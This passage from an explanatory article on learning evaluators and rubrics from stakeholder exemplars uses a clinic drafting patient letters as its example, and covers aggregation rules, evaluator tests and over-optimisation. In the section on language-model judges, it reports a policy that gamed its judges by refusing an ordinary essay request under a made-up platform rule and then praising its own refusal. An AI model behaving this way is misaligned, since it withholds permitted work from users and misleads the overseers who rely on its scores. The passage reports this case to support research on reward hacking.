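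Agreeing with a description of one's taste is also weak evidence that the description is accurate. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked about 900 people to make 20 choices each, half of them between actions in moral dilemmas and half between movies. One group saw three guesses about their preferences after each choice and could keep or remove each guess. Another group could re-rate the guesses on a five-point scale, from "skip" to "love" in the movie version. The table shows how much these corrections changed prediction accuracy, in percentage points.

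| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Re-rate | +2.3 | +2.6 |

When participants kept or removed the model's guesses about their taste in movies, its predictions didn't become more accurate, yet participants clearly preferred the corrected summary of their taste to the original. A doctor may likewise say that a rubric sounds right when it doesn't predict their judgments any better. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is encouraging for people who have only a few exemplars.

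### Learning from ready-made rubrics

*ARCANE* starts with rubrics instead of inferring criteria from examples. Expert annotators wrote 9 to 12 weighted criteria for each of 219 work tasks, such as assigning tables to vendors at an event. These "gold" rubrics defined the stakeholder's true utility. A manager model learned to question a simulated stakeholder and write its own rubric, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was the gold rubric's score for a worker model's output.

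On 44 new tasks, the worker's outputs scored 0.58 on average without a rubric, 0.62 with the manager's rubric and 0.70 with the gold rubric. When the system also chose the best of eight outputs, the scores were 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81 respectively. The manager's rubrics were therefore more useful for choosing between outputs than for guiding a single attempt.

A gold rubric can score any output, including a bad one, so the engineer doesn't have to guess what the stakeholder would have rejected. But someone had to write roughly 2,600 criteria. The gold rubrics also define the true utility, so the results can't show how much of a real person's taste a rubric leaves out.

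*ARCANE* argues that starting from rubrics loses no generality, because scores, comparisons and choices from a list all identify the same ordering of outputs. Its proof assumes unlimited data and three conditions:

- Coverage: the outputs in training come from the same source as those the evaluator will judge later.
- Realisability: some setting of the evaluator's parameters predicts the target exactly. For a comparison, the target is the probability that the stakeholder prefers one output to the other.
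- A strictly proper loss: the expected loss is lowest only when the prediction equals the target.

Under the third condition, any wrong prediction increases the average loss. Under the second, some evaluator makes no wrong predictions, so the evaluator with the lowest loss makes none either, at least on the outputs that the first condition covers. In each case the target rises with utility, so this evaluator ranks outputs as the stakeholder would.

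Exemplars alone don't meet these conditions. If approval counts as a score of 1, an evaluator that gives everything a 1 fits the exemplars perfectly. They also fail the coverage condition, because the archive contains no bad drafts and the evaluator will later have to judge some.

One could also treat each letter as a choice from a list. The loss then depends on the other items in the list, because the choice probabilities must add up to 1. The proof therefore covers a letter that a doctor picked from five saved drafts, if her choices follow the Boltzmann model that this version assumes. For the archive, the engineer would have to fill in the list with a model's drafts. The loss could still be calculated, but the proof would be about choices the doctors never made. In the cholesterol example, the wrong reference distribution alone reversed the order of the letters.

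Even a correct ordering may not be enough, because *ARCANE* defines the stakeholder's utility as ordinal but trains its manager on average scores, which require cardinal utility. *ARCANE* also acknowledges that its method has no safeguard against criteria that correlate with utility without causing it, such as length in the cholesterol letters. A stakeholder can edit the criteria, but only if she reads them and recognises the problem.

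### Tastes that resist being stated

A rubric may miss some of what a doctor values. A yes-or-no criterion can't distinguish a warm letter from a slightly warmer one, and a weighted sum can't express that warmth matters only if the facts are right. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, rather than when a program added up fixed weights. But with a single rating, the doctor can still read the criteria but no longer sees how much each one contributed. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that turning a checklist into one number may also produce scores that aren't comparable between prompts. A score of 0.8 may mean something different for a biopsy letter than for a cholesterol letter.

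People can't always explain their judgments, either. Most participants in the self-driving study felt they could, but one decided three or four of the hardest cases on "vibes". In the same study, neural networks that learned only from labels predicted people's choices better than a language model that had their explanations.

Words seem to lose less information about what people value when the options differ in familiar ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues described moral dilemmas and movies with ten named dimensions each, such as emotional depth. These covered only about 15% of the variation between options, but they predicted people's choices at least about as well as ten unnamed dimensions that a standard statistical method had selected to cover as much variation as possible. Fifteen named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers written by language models, which resemble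 letters more than movies do. The researchers didn't test how well those fifteen dimensions predicted anyone's choices.

The clinic can use both criteria and exemplars. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based judging, supports few-shot calibration, which gives the judge examples as well as criteria. The rubric could list warmth as a criterion, and two or three approved letters could show what these doctors mean by warm. If a doctor prefers a lower-scoring draft and can't say why, the engineer should add that draft to the examples rather than press her for a criterion, since the one she gives could be wrong.

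## Combining evaluators learned from several stakeholders

So far, the clinic's engineer has tried to serve only the doctors. Suppose the clinic also asks patients for letters they found clear and receives 30. PARED could keep separate evaluators for adults and children because each answer had one audience, but a letter about a test result must serve both the doctor who signs it and the patient who reads it. The engineer can pool the two sets of letters and fit a single evaluator, or fit a separate evaluator for each group and combine their scores.

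### Pooling the exemplars

If both groups' letters cover similar records, the pooled exemplars have the distribution

p(y|x) = Σ sᵢ · pᵢ(y|x)

where pᵢ is the distribution of stakeholder i's exemplars and sᵢ is the share of the pool that they supplied. With 300 letters from doctors and 30 from patients, the doctors' weight is 0.91 and the patients' is 0.09. Nobody decided that patients should count for a tenth as much. The doctors simply had an archive.

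The table shows how this affects the cholesterol letters. It assumes that the reference distribution contains equal numbers of the three types.

| | Short | Detailed | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' exemplars | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Patients' exemplars | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Pool of 300 doctors' and 30 patients' letters | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Pool with equal weights | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Average of the two groups' log density ratios | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.31 |

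The engineer can correct the imbalance by counting each patient's letter ten times. But even the equally weighted pool ranks detailed letters last, although both groups rank them second and the average of the two learned utilities ranks them first. This happens because pooling averages the density ratios, whereas averaging the utilities averages the logarithms of those ratios. Short letters have a ratio of 1.8 for doctors and 0.3 for patients. The average is 1.05, which is higher than the 0.9 for detailed letters. Averaging the logarithms gives the patients' low ratio much more weight. Pooling therefore favours letters that one group loves, even if the other group dislikes them.

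*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes training one reward model on feedback from diverse sources as an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences. This criticism applies to exemplars too, but a policy that only imitates the pooled exemplars has the advantage of resembling a random dictatorship, a rule that chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this rule no group can use false rankings to raise the probability of its favourite option above the group's share of the population. It also shows that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to implement the rule, because two populations with different first choices can produce the same comparison frequencies.

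Exemplars come closer to revealing first choices if people submit the kind of letter they like best. If the weights also match the population, ordinary fine-tuning on the pool approximates a random dictatorship. If the engineer optimises the pooled reward harder, the policy no longer preserves the pool's proportions. With the original 300 and 30 letters and β at a tenth of b, it would write short letters 99.8% of the time.

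Pooling makes more sense when everyone wants the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes methods that assume one shared reward and a separate noise level for each demonstrator, so more reliable demonstrators have more influence. These methods could suit five doctors who differ mainly in how careful they are. They would tend to treat patients' different wishes as noise if applied to doctors and patients together.

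### What happens to pooled comparisons

Most research on conflicting stakeholders starts from comparisons, so it applies to exemplars only by analogy. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an output to a randomly chosen alternative.

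Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and -1 to the other 80%. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of students prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns from their comparisons to leave it out. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

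Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people like much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, so DPO prefers it. If the same readers supplied exemplars according to the Boltzmann model, with b = 1 and a uniform reference, the pool would be 39% short, 22% medium and 39% long. The medium summary would be the least common, which matches its low average utility, although the pooled exemplars did not match the average for the cholesterol letters. Neither pooling comparisons nor pooling exemplars reliably maximises average utility,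 and the two methods can err in opposite directions.

The relative size of groups also matters when a reward model learns from comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained single reward models on comparisons from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

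Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy first learns a separate reward model for each group, without being told which users belong to which group. Their algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retrains the models on their assigned users, and repeats. After four rounds, every user was in the correct group. They then trained a policy to raise the average score of whichever group was worst off. Judged by GPT-4, this policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on a single reward from the 10:1 data beat the starting model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

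The clinic could sort unlabelled exemplars in a similar way if it knew which letters came from the same person. But finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores from different evaluators, and exemplars don't put those scores on a common scale.

### How doubling one evaluator's scores changes the choice

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) starts from exemplars. Each person has a private reward and supplies demonstrations, and a social welfare function combines the rewards by turning everyone's utilities into one number. To use such a function at the clinic, the engineer would have to decide how one point from the doctors' evaluator compares with one from the patients'.

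The letters don't determine how to balance two stakeholders' utilities, because they leave each utility's scale undetermined. With one stakeholder, the engineer can compensate by adjusting β. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) implies the same for utilities that are weighted sums of features. But with two stakeholders, β applies to the combined objective, so adjusting it can't correct the balance between them.

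Suppose the clinic has drafted three new letters, P, Q and R, for one patient. The Nash product multiplies the stakeholders' gains over a fallback, the outcome if they reach no agreement. Here the fallback scores zero for both groups. In the last two columns, the engineer has doubled the patients' scores. The doubled scores fit the patients' exemplars as well as the original ones.

| Letter | Doctors | Patients | Sum | Nash product | Sum, doubled | Nash product, doubled |
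|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | **1.0** | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.20** | **1.3** | **0.40** |

The sum is highest for P on the first scale and for R on the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash product is highest for R on both scales, because doubling one stakeholder's gains doubles every product.

The max-min rule picks the letter whose lowest score is highest. Among these three letters it picks R on both scales, but rescaling can change its choice too. Compare R with a fourth letter, S, which scores 0.9 for doctors and 0.3 for patients. The lowest scores are 0.4 for R and 0.3 for S, so max-min picks R. Doubling the patients' scores changes the lowest scores to 0.5 for R and 0.6 for S, so max-min picks S.

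### What each rule needs

| Rule | What it maximises | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | The total, or a weighted total | How one stakeholder's unit compares with another's |
| Max-min | The lowest score | How both the units and the zeros compare |
| Nash product | The product of gains over a fallback | The fallback, and each stakeholder's gains up to a scale factor |

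When the clinic chooses between letters for one patient, adding a constant to the doctors' scores raises every letter's total equally, so the sum doesn't require a common zero. But max-min requires a common zero because the same constant can change which group appears worse off.

The sum can also hide inequality, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same total as 0.5 and 0.5. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and transforms the individual scores before adding them.

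The Nash product doesn't require comparing the stakeholders' units, but it treats equal proportional gains as equally important. Raising the patients' gain from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising the doctors' from 0.4 to 0.8, even if patients care much more than doctors about how a letter reads. The differences between drafts within each stakeholder's utility also have to be accurate, so the engineer depends more on the Boltzmann model than when only ranking drafts for one stakeholder.

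The choice of fallback can also change which output wins. With a fallback of zero for both groups, S has the higher Nash product, 0.27 to 0.20. If the clinic would otherwise send a standard template that scores 0 for doctors and 0.2 for patients, the products become 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 for S and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10 for R, so R wins.

An actual letter, such as this template, is a good fallback because both evaluators can score it. Subtracting the template's score from a draft's then cancels the unknown constant for each record. The engineer should first discard any draft that scores below the template for either group, because multiplying two negative differences gives a positive number, which would look like a gain.

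Shirali and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this preference for the Nash product. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank outputs the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, which rules out max-min and the Nash product. But they assume that everyone's choices follow the same known noise formula, which fixes the units and leaves only the constants unknown. With exemplars the units are unknown as well, so weighted sums don't rank outputs consistently either. The theorem also covers only rules that use just an output's own scores, and the Nash product at the clinic also uses the template's scores.

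An engineer who prefers the sum or max-min has to normalise the evaluators to a common scale. Setting b = 1 for everyone is already a normalisation, because it assumes both groups chose equally carefully. If patients sent in the first decent letter they found, their utilities will look flat and count for less in the sum.

Another option is to stretch each group's scores to run from 0 to 1. For P, Q and R this gives totals of 1, 1 and 1.17, so R wins whichever scale the patients' scores started on. But adding a letter that nobody would send can change the choice. If it scores 0 for doctors and −0.6 for patients, the patients' range doubles, the totals for P and R become 1.5 and 1.33, and P wins. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labelers' payments, has a similar weakness. Percentile ranks avoid units, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging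 them gives the Borda count, which underweights strong preferences like those of the students who need the grant.

### Where the weights can come from

The exemplars don't determine a normalisation, so somebody has to choose one, preferably openly and before scoring any drafts. Otherwise, scores can depend on how a draft presents its content. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* rewrote travel plans for groups of two to eight people without changing their content, and asked language models to score each version. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers moved one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

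A judge then estimated each traveller's satisfaction separately. When the judge also chose the weights, the variance between versions of the same plan was 58% higher for eight travellers than for two. With equal weights and the same satisfaction estimates, it was only 20% higher.

The DECOMPR method sets the weights from the travellers' requests before evaluating any plan, and gives more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. In an illustrative example, three travellers have satisfaction levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give a score of 0.72. DECOMPR gives the first traveller, who has the most requirements, a weight of 0.67, and the score falls to 0.55.

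The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on this reward and compared it with the same model trained on a judge's single overall score:

| | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| Trained on one overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Trained on DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

DECOMPR starts from written profiles of the travellers, not from exemplars, and adds up their satisfaction scores as if a given score meant the same thing for everyone. An engineer could replace these scores with ones from evaluators learned from exemplars, but fixing the weights in advance would only keep the weights from drifting without showing that they were right.

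Past decisions could provide some evidence about the right weights. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to infer how a decision maker trades off people's utilities. They assume that the decision maker maximises a weighted power mean:

M = (Σ wᵢ · uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, which must be positive, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula is a weighted sum when p = 1, and it becomes a weighted Nash product as p approaches 0 and max-min as p falls towards minus infinity. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses another family of rules, with a single parameter that shifts the emphasis from the lowest reward to the highest.

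Pardeshi and colleagues learn p and the weights from choices between pairs of options whose utilities are already known. For d people, they prove that the number of choices needed grows no faster than about d · log d, or log d if the weights are known. They tested the method with utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 stakeholders of a food-donation charity, but simulated the decisions. The estimates improved with more data, although p was harder to learn from choices than from numerical welfare values.

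This method doesn't start from exemplars either, but the clinic could use it after learning the evaluators from exemplars. Suppose a manager who answers to both groups chose letter R over letter S. With equal weights, this implies that p is below about −1.1. If the patients' scores are doubled and the weights stay equal, no value of p fits the choice. But if the engineer learns the weights as well, doubling no longer matters for any finite p, because different weights can cancel it exactly. It still matters under max-min, which ignores the weights. For finite p, the manager's choices would then show how to trade off the doctors' scores against the patients' scores, which the exemplars don't show.

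A clinic that can't settle on weights could look for a policy that does reasonably well under many of them. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose such a method for comparisons. "Nash" here refers to the equilibrium of a game, not to the Nash product. The method looks for a policy that wins as many comparisons as possible against a rival policy while an adversary changes the preference probabilities within a set limit. For a finite list of responses, they prove that their algorithm comes within a small approximation error of the best possible worst-case win rate.

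In one test, one simulated group preferred detailed continuations of film reviews, another preferred concise ones, and a third preferred balanced ones. Ahmed and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the groups and then varied the mix. At every setting in the main comparison, the robust policy was preferred to a non-robust one under at least 77% of the sampled mixes, averaged over prompts. They say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee.

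Win rates don't need a common unit because each comparison counts as one vote, but they don't measure how strongly people feel. The method is therefore useful if the clinic is unsure how much weight to give patients. It gives less protection to a group that would be outvoted under every plausible weighting.

### Few exemplars, or carefully chosen ones

Thirty letters may be too few to fit a separate evaluator for patients. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents a way to estimate several experts' goals jointly from their demonstrations, using prior assumptions about how closely those goals are related. Each expert's data then helps estimate the others' goals, which can still differ.

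In a simple version, the engineer could estimate each feature's weight for a group of stakeholders as

(n · group's own estimate + 30 · shared estimate) / (n + 30)

where n is the group's number of exemplars, and the 30 sets how strongly the engineer expects the groups to agree. The patients' estimate would lie halfway between their own letters and the shared estimate, while the doctors' would be 91% their own. The shared estimate should give both groups equal weight. If it came from the pooled letters, it would mostly reflect the doctors and pull the patients' evaluator towards them.

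With max-min, an error from a noisy evaluator can also determine the whole choice if it makes the patients look worst off, whereas in a sum it affects only one term. Before using max-min, the engineer should therefore check whether leaving out a few of the patients' letters changes the choice.

Stakeholders who know how the clinic will use their letters may also choose them strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. With exemplars, a group can exaggerate its preference by submitting almost only its favourite kind of letter. Suppose the doctors submit 96% short letters and 2% of each other type, instead of their honest 60%, 30% and 10%. The average log ratio is then −0.07 for short letters, −1.46 for detailed ones and −1.11 for personal ones, so short letters replace detailed ones at the top.

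Rescaling both groups' utilities to run from 0 to 1 limits the doctors' gain, because short and personal letters then tie for first place. But the detailed letters, which were the best compromise under honest reporting, still lose. Max-min and DECOMPR create a different incentive to misreport, since both favour stakeholders who seem hard to satisfy. Under the Nash product, a group gains by overstating how good the fallback is for it.

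The engineer can reduce the problem by drawing exemplars at random from signed letters instead of asking doctors to select them. The doctors signed the existing 300 letters before anyone planned to train an evaluator, so they had no reason to exaggerate. They are more likely to exaggerate in letters they sign after learning of the plan. The clinic could invite a random sample of patients to contribute letters and limit how many each person can send, so that a few determined volunteers don't supply most of the exemplars.

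## Testing whether an evaluator reflects what the stakeholder values

The 300 approved letters include no comparisons to test the clinic's evaluator against, so the engineer has to go back to the doctors with new letters. The table lists three tests, from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What the doctors compare | The evaluator passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Pairs of letters that played no part in its training | It usually gives the higher score to the letter they prefer |
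| Selection | Its favourite of sixteen drafts by one model, and a random draft from the same sixteen | They usually prefer its favourite |
| Training | Letters from before and after the policy trains on its scores | They prefer the later letters, and still do as training continues |

An evaluator that makes one rare kind of mistake can pass the ranking test and still fail the others. Suppose one draft in a hundred repeats its reassuring paragraph three times. Doctors dislike these letters, but the evaluator scores them about 1 point above ordinary drafts, whose scores are close together. Only 2% of random pairs contain such a letter, so the mistake lowers accuracy in the ranking test by at most two percentage points. But 15% of sets of sixteen drafts contain one, and the evaluator picks it every time. If the engineer trains on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy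 writes repetitive letters 99.6% of the time.

### Agreement on held-out comparisons

Suppose a doctor compares 200 pairs of letters and the evaluator agrees with her on 140, or 70%. Another 200 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 63% to 76%. The evaluator is clearly better than guessing, but its true agreement rate could easily be 65% or 75%. At two minutes a letter, 200 pairs already take more than 13 hours, and halving the width of the interval would take about 800 pairs.

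The interval also assumes that the engineer tested only one evaluator. If they tested 20 equally good ones on the same pairs and kept the best, luck alone could inflate its result by about 6 points. Testing a trivial rule on the same pairs also helps. If always choosing the longer letter agrees with the doctor 68% of the time, the evaluator may have learned little besides length.

Whether 70% is a good result depends on how consistent the doctor is. Suppose she judges the same pairs again some weeks later and gives the same answer 80% of the time. It is tempting to treat 80% as the highest score an evaluator could get, but a perfect evaluator might do better, because both of her answers contain noise and the evaluator's would contain none. If she has a stable preference in every pair and reports it with probability q, her two answers agree with probability

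q² + (1 − q)²

This is 0.8 when q is about 0.89, so an evaluator that always knew her stable preference would match about 89% of her answers. At the other extreme, she might be certain about 60% of the pairs and answer the rest at random. She would again agree with herself 80% of the time, but no evaluator could match more than 80% of her answers on average. The ceiling on an evaluator's average score is therefore between 80% and 89%. An evaluator that scores 70% has found her stable preference in about 76% of all pairs in the first case. In the second case, it has found her preference in about 83% of the pairs she is certain about.

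*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good procedure for collecting repeat answers, although its annotators judged how similar two texts were, not which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, so a habit of favouring whichever text came first would produce inconsistent answers. The study also included pairs of identical texts to catch careless annotators.

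Real people may be less consistent than 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They could also answer "about the same", so this figure isn't directly comparable with one from forced choices. But if the clinic's doctor were this inconsistent, the ceiling would be between 68% and 80%, and an evaluator that matched 70% of her answers would be doing well. The researchers found the "slightly better" judgments so unreliable that they tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". The clinic could ask its doctor to make the same distinction, because an evaluator's mistakes on clear cases matter most.

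### Choosing among one model's drafts

Evaluators that rank well tend to select well. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark Zeng and colleagues used to test their rewards, covers 113 reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well a model picked the best of several answers. Individual evaluators can still depart from this trend. PARED's evaluator for adults was good at recognising exemplars, but the draft it scored highest was barely better than a random one.

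The clinic can run the selection test. With 100 patients, the evaluator's top draft would have to win about 60 comparisons before the engineer could rule out chance, since the interval for 60 wins runs from 50% to 69%. A good evaluator may still fail if the sixteen drafts are so similar that even a doctor's own favourite would rarely beat a random one. The engineer can check this by having a doctor pick from a few of the sets.

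Accuracy on a general benchmark is a worse guide to training. In *RewardBench 2*, training results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on *RewardBench 2* tended to improve the policy less, and that accuracy on prompts similar to those in training was a better guide. The study measured improvement with another reward model rather than human judgment, but the clinic should still follow its advice and test its evaluator on its own patients' records, with drafts from the policy it plans to train.

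*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests evaluators on individual people's preferences. It uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between an evaluator's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. An evaluator's accuracy on this benchmark predicted its success at selection and training better than its accuracy on other benchmarks did.

### How training can make outputs worse

Over-optimisation means training against an evaluator past the point where higher scores mean better outputs. Suppose doctors value a letter 1 point more for every extra 100 words up to 300 words, and 1 point less for every 100 words after that. The evaluator learned from letters of 100 to 250 words, so it adds a point per 100 words at any length. It ranks every letter in that range correctly. But a policy that starts with 200-word letters and trains on these scores will write longer and longer letters. They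 improve up to 300 words, then get worse, and past 400 words they are worse than at the start, while their scores rise throughout.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" evaluator in place of people. They trained other evaluators on its judgments, trained policies against those evaluators, and then scored the policies with the gold evaluator. The policies' scores from the evaluators they were trained against kept rising, but their gold scores rose and then fell.

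One remedy is to stop training at the turning point and ask the stakeholder for new feedback. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a policy against a proxy evaluator standing in for the expert, collected new critiques from the expert, updated the proxy and resumed training. In some runs they stopped when the expert's ratings fell, and in others after a fixed number of steps. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for research proposals in AI alignment. The proxy started as the same model as the policy. A stronger Claude model played the expert and gave each output a written critique and a score out of 100.

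Training each policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of this improvement the other methods recovered with fewer expert judgments.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
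| A rubric in its prompt, rewritten each round | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques each round | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques each round | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The expert's scores seem to have added little to the critiques. A story proxy that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both. One that learned only from the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update, although, unlike the other two, it also gave a number without writing out any reasoning. This is encouraging for stakeholders who can explain what is wrong with a letter but struggle to rate it.

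Ye and Benton also trained the original policy separately on each of the story proxies from three successive rounds. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories. Training on the second or third proxy recovered the whole improvement, but training on the first did not. The first proxy had learned only from critiques of the original policy's stories, while the other two had also learned from critiques of the policy's later stories.

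The mathematics helps to explain why early agreement guarantees so little. Suppose a training step raises each output's probability in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds the average for that prompt. The expert's average rating then changes by roughly

η · average of (expert's rating × output's proxy score above the prompt's average)

where η is the size of the step. The change is positive if the expert's ratings and the proxy's scores are positively correlated on the policy's current outputs. But after the step the policy writes different outputs, and the correlation has to hold for those too. In the experiments it fell as training went on. The formula also tended to predict improvement even while the expert's ratings were falling, perhaps because some failures, such as incoherent or very long stories, arrived suddenly.

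The checks would take the clinic less time than the updates. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert judgments per check in the runs that tracked over-optimisation. A doctor would need a little over three hours to make that many judgments about letters. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories started with 3,000 critiques, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so the engineer should save the policy regularly and return to an earlier version when the doctors' opinion of its letters drops.

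### When a language model plays the stakeholder

No people judged the outputs in these experiments, and using a language model in the stakeholder's role can hide failures that the training test should reveal. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen judges learned to predict its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha on held-out answers.

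| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning without the gold judge's examples | 0.85 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

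Choosing by agreement alone would have meant using the large judge with rubrics, but policies trained with it ended up with low gold scores. Policies trained with a much smaller judge scored very well, even though that judge had lower agreement. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than 0.01 in agreement but led to opposite results. Neither larger judges without reasoning nor a KL penalty prevented the decline in gold scores, though the larger judges delayed it.

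But the high gold scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a high-scoring Llama policy. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform's policy forbade such writing. It then marked the end of its response, praised its own refusal and made up a rule that banned the request. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, but the judge still gave these responses high scores.

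The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A person would have noticed the problem after reading one answer. If the clinic uses a language model to monitor training, a doctor should still read about ten letters at every check.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends checking a language model's preference judgments against real people's where possible. Even a model with perfectly consistent preferences can differ from the person it represents.

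### When the doctor's standard changes

All three tests treat the doctor's answers as correct, but her standard may change while she gives them. A doctor who has never seen a letter with three paragraphs of reassurance may have no view on how much reassurance is too much until she has read a few. Similarly, many people in the study by Blair and colleagues changed their idea of respectful behaviour while they explained it.

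Repeating comparisons can help distinguish a change in the stakeholder's standard from noise. Suppose the doctor judges 200 pairs of letters twice and changes her answer on 40. If these changes are random slips, she is as likely to slip the first time as the second, so about as many changes should go from the shorter letter to the longer one as the other way, even if she usually prefers longer letters. If 32 of the 40 go from shorter to longer, her standard has almost certainly shifted.

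The engineer then has to decide which standard to use, and the newer one isn't always better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences change when they learn or reflect, but also when they adapt to what is available. If the doctor heard from a patient that a common phrase was frightening, her newer answers are better informed. If she has read 500 bland drafts and stopped noticing the blandness, her older answers may be a better guide. Her choices alone don't show which of these happened, just as they don't show which choices reflect her values and which are mistakes, so the engineer has to ask her what changed.

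If all 300 letters in the clinic's archive predate the change, an evaluator that fits them perfectly will fail a ranking test based on her current answers. The engineer should therefore record the date of every approval and comparison and include a few old pairs in each new round.

### Why preferences may not be values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more basic objection, which applies to comparisons and scores as well as exemplars. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People express those reasons with concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe and judge. An evaluator that learns only the ranking may therefore generalise to new cases in ways that people would reject if they thought about their reasons.

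One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option by several standards, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts. A utility function represents at most the result of the weighing, and it requires complete preferences, which people may not have.

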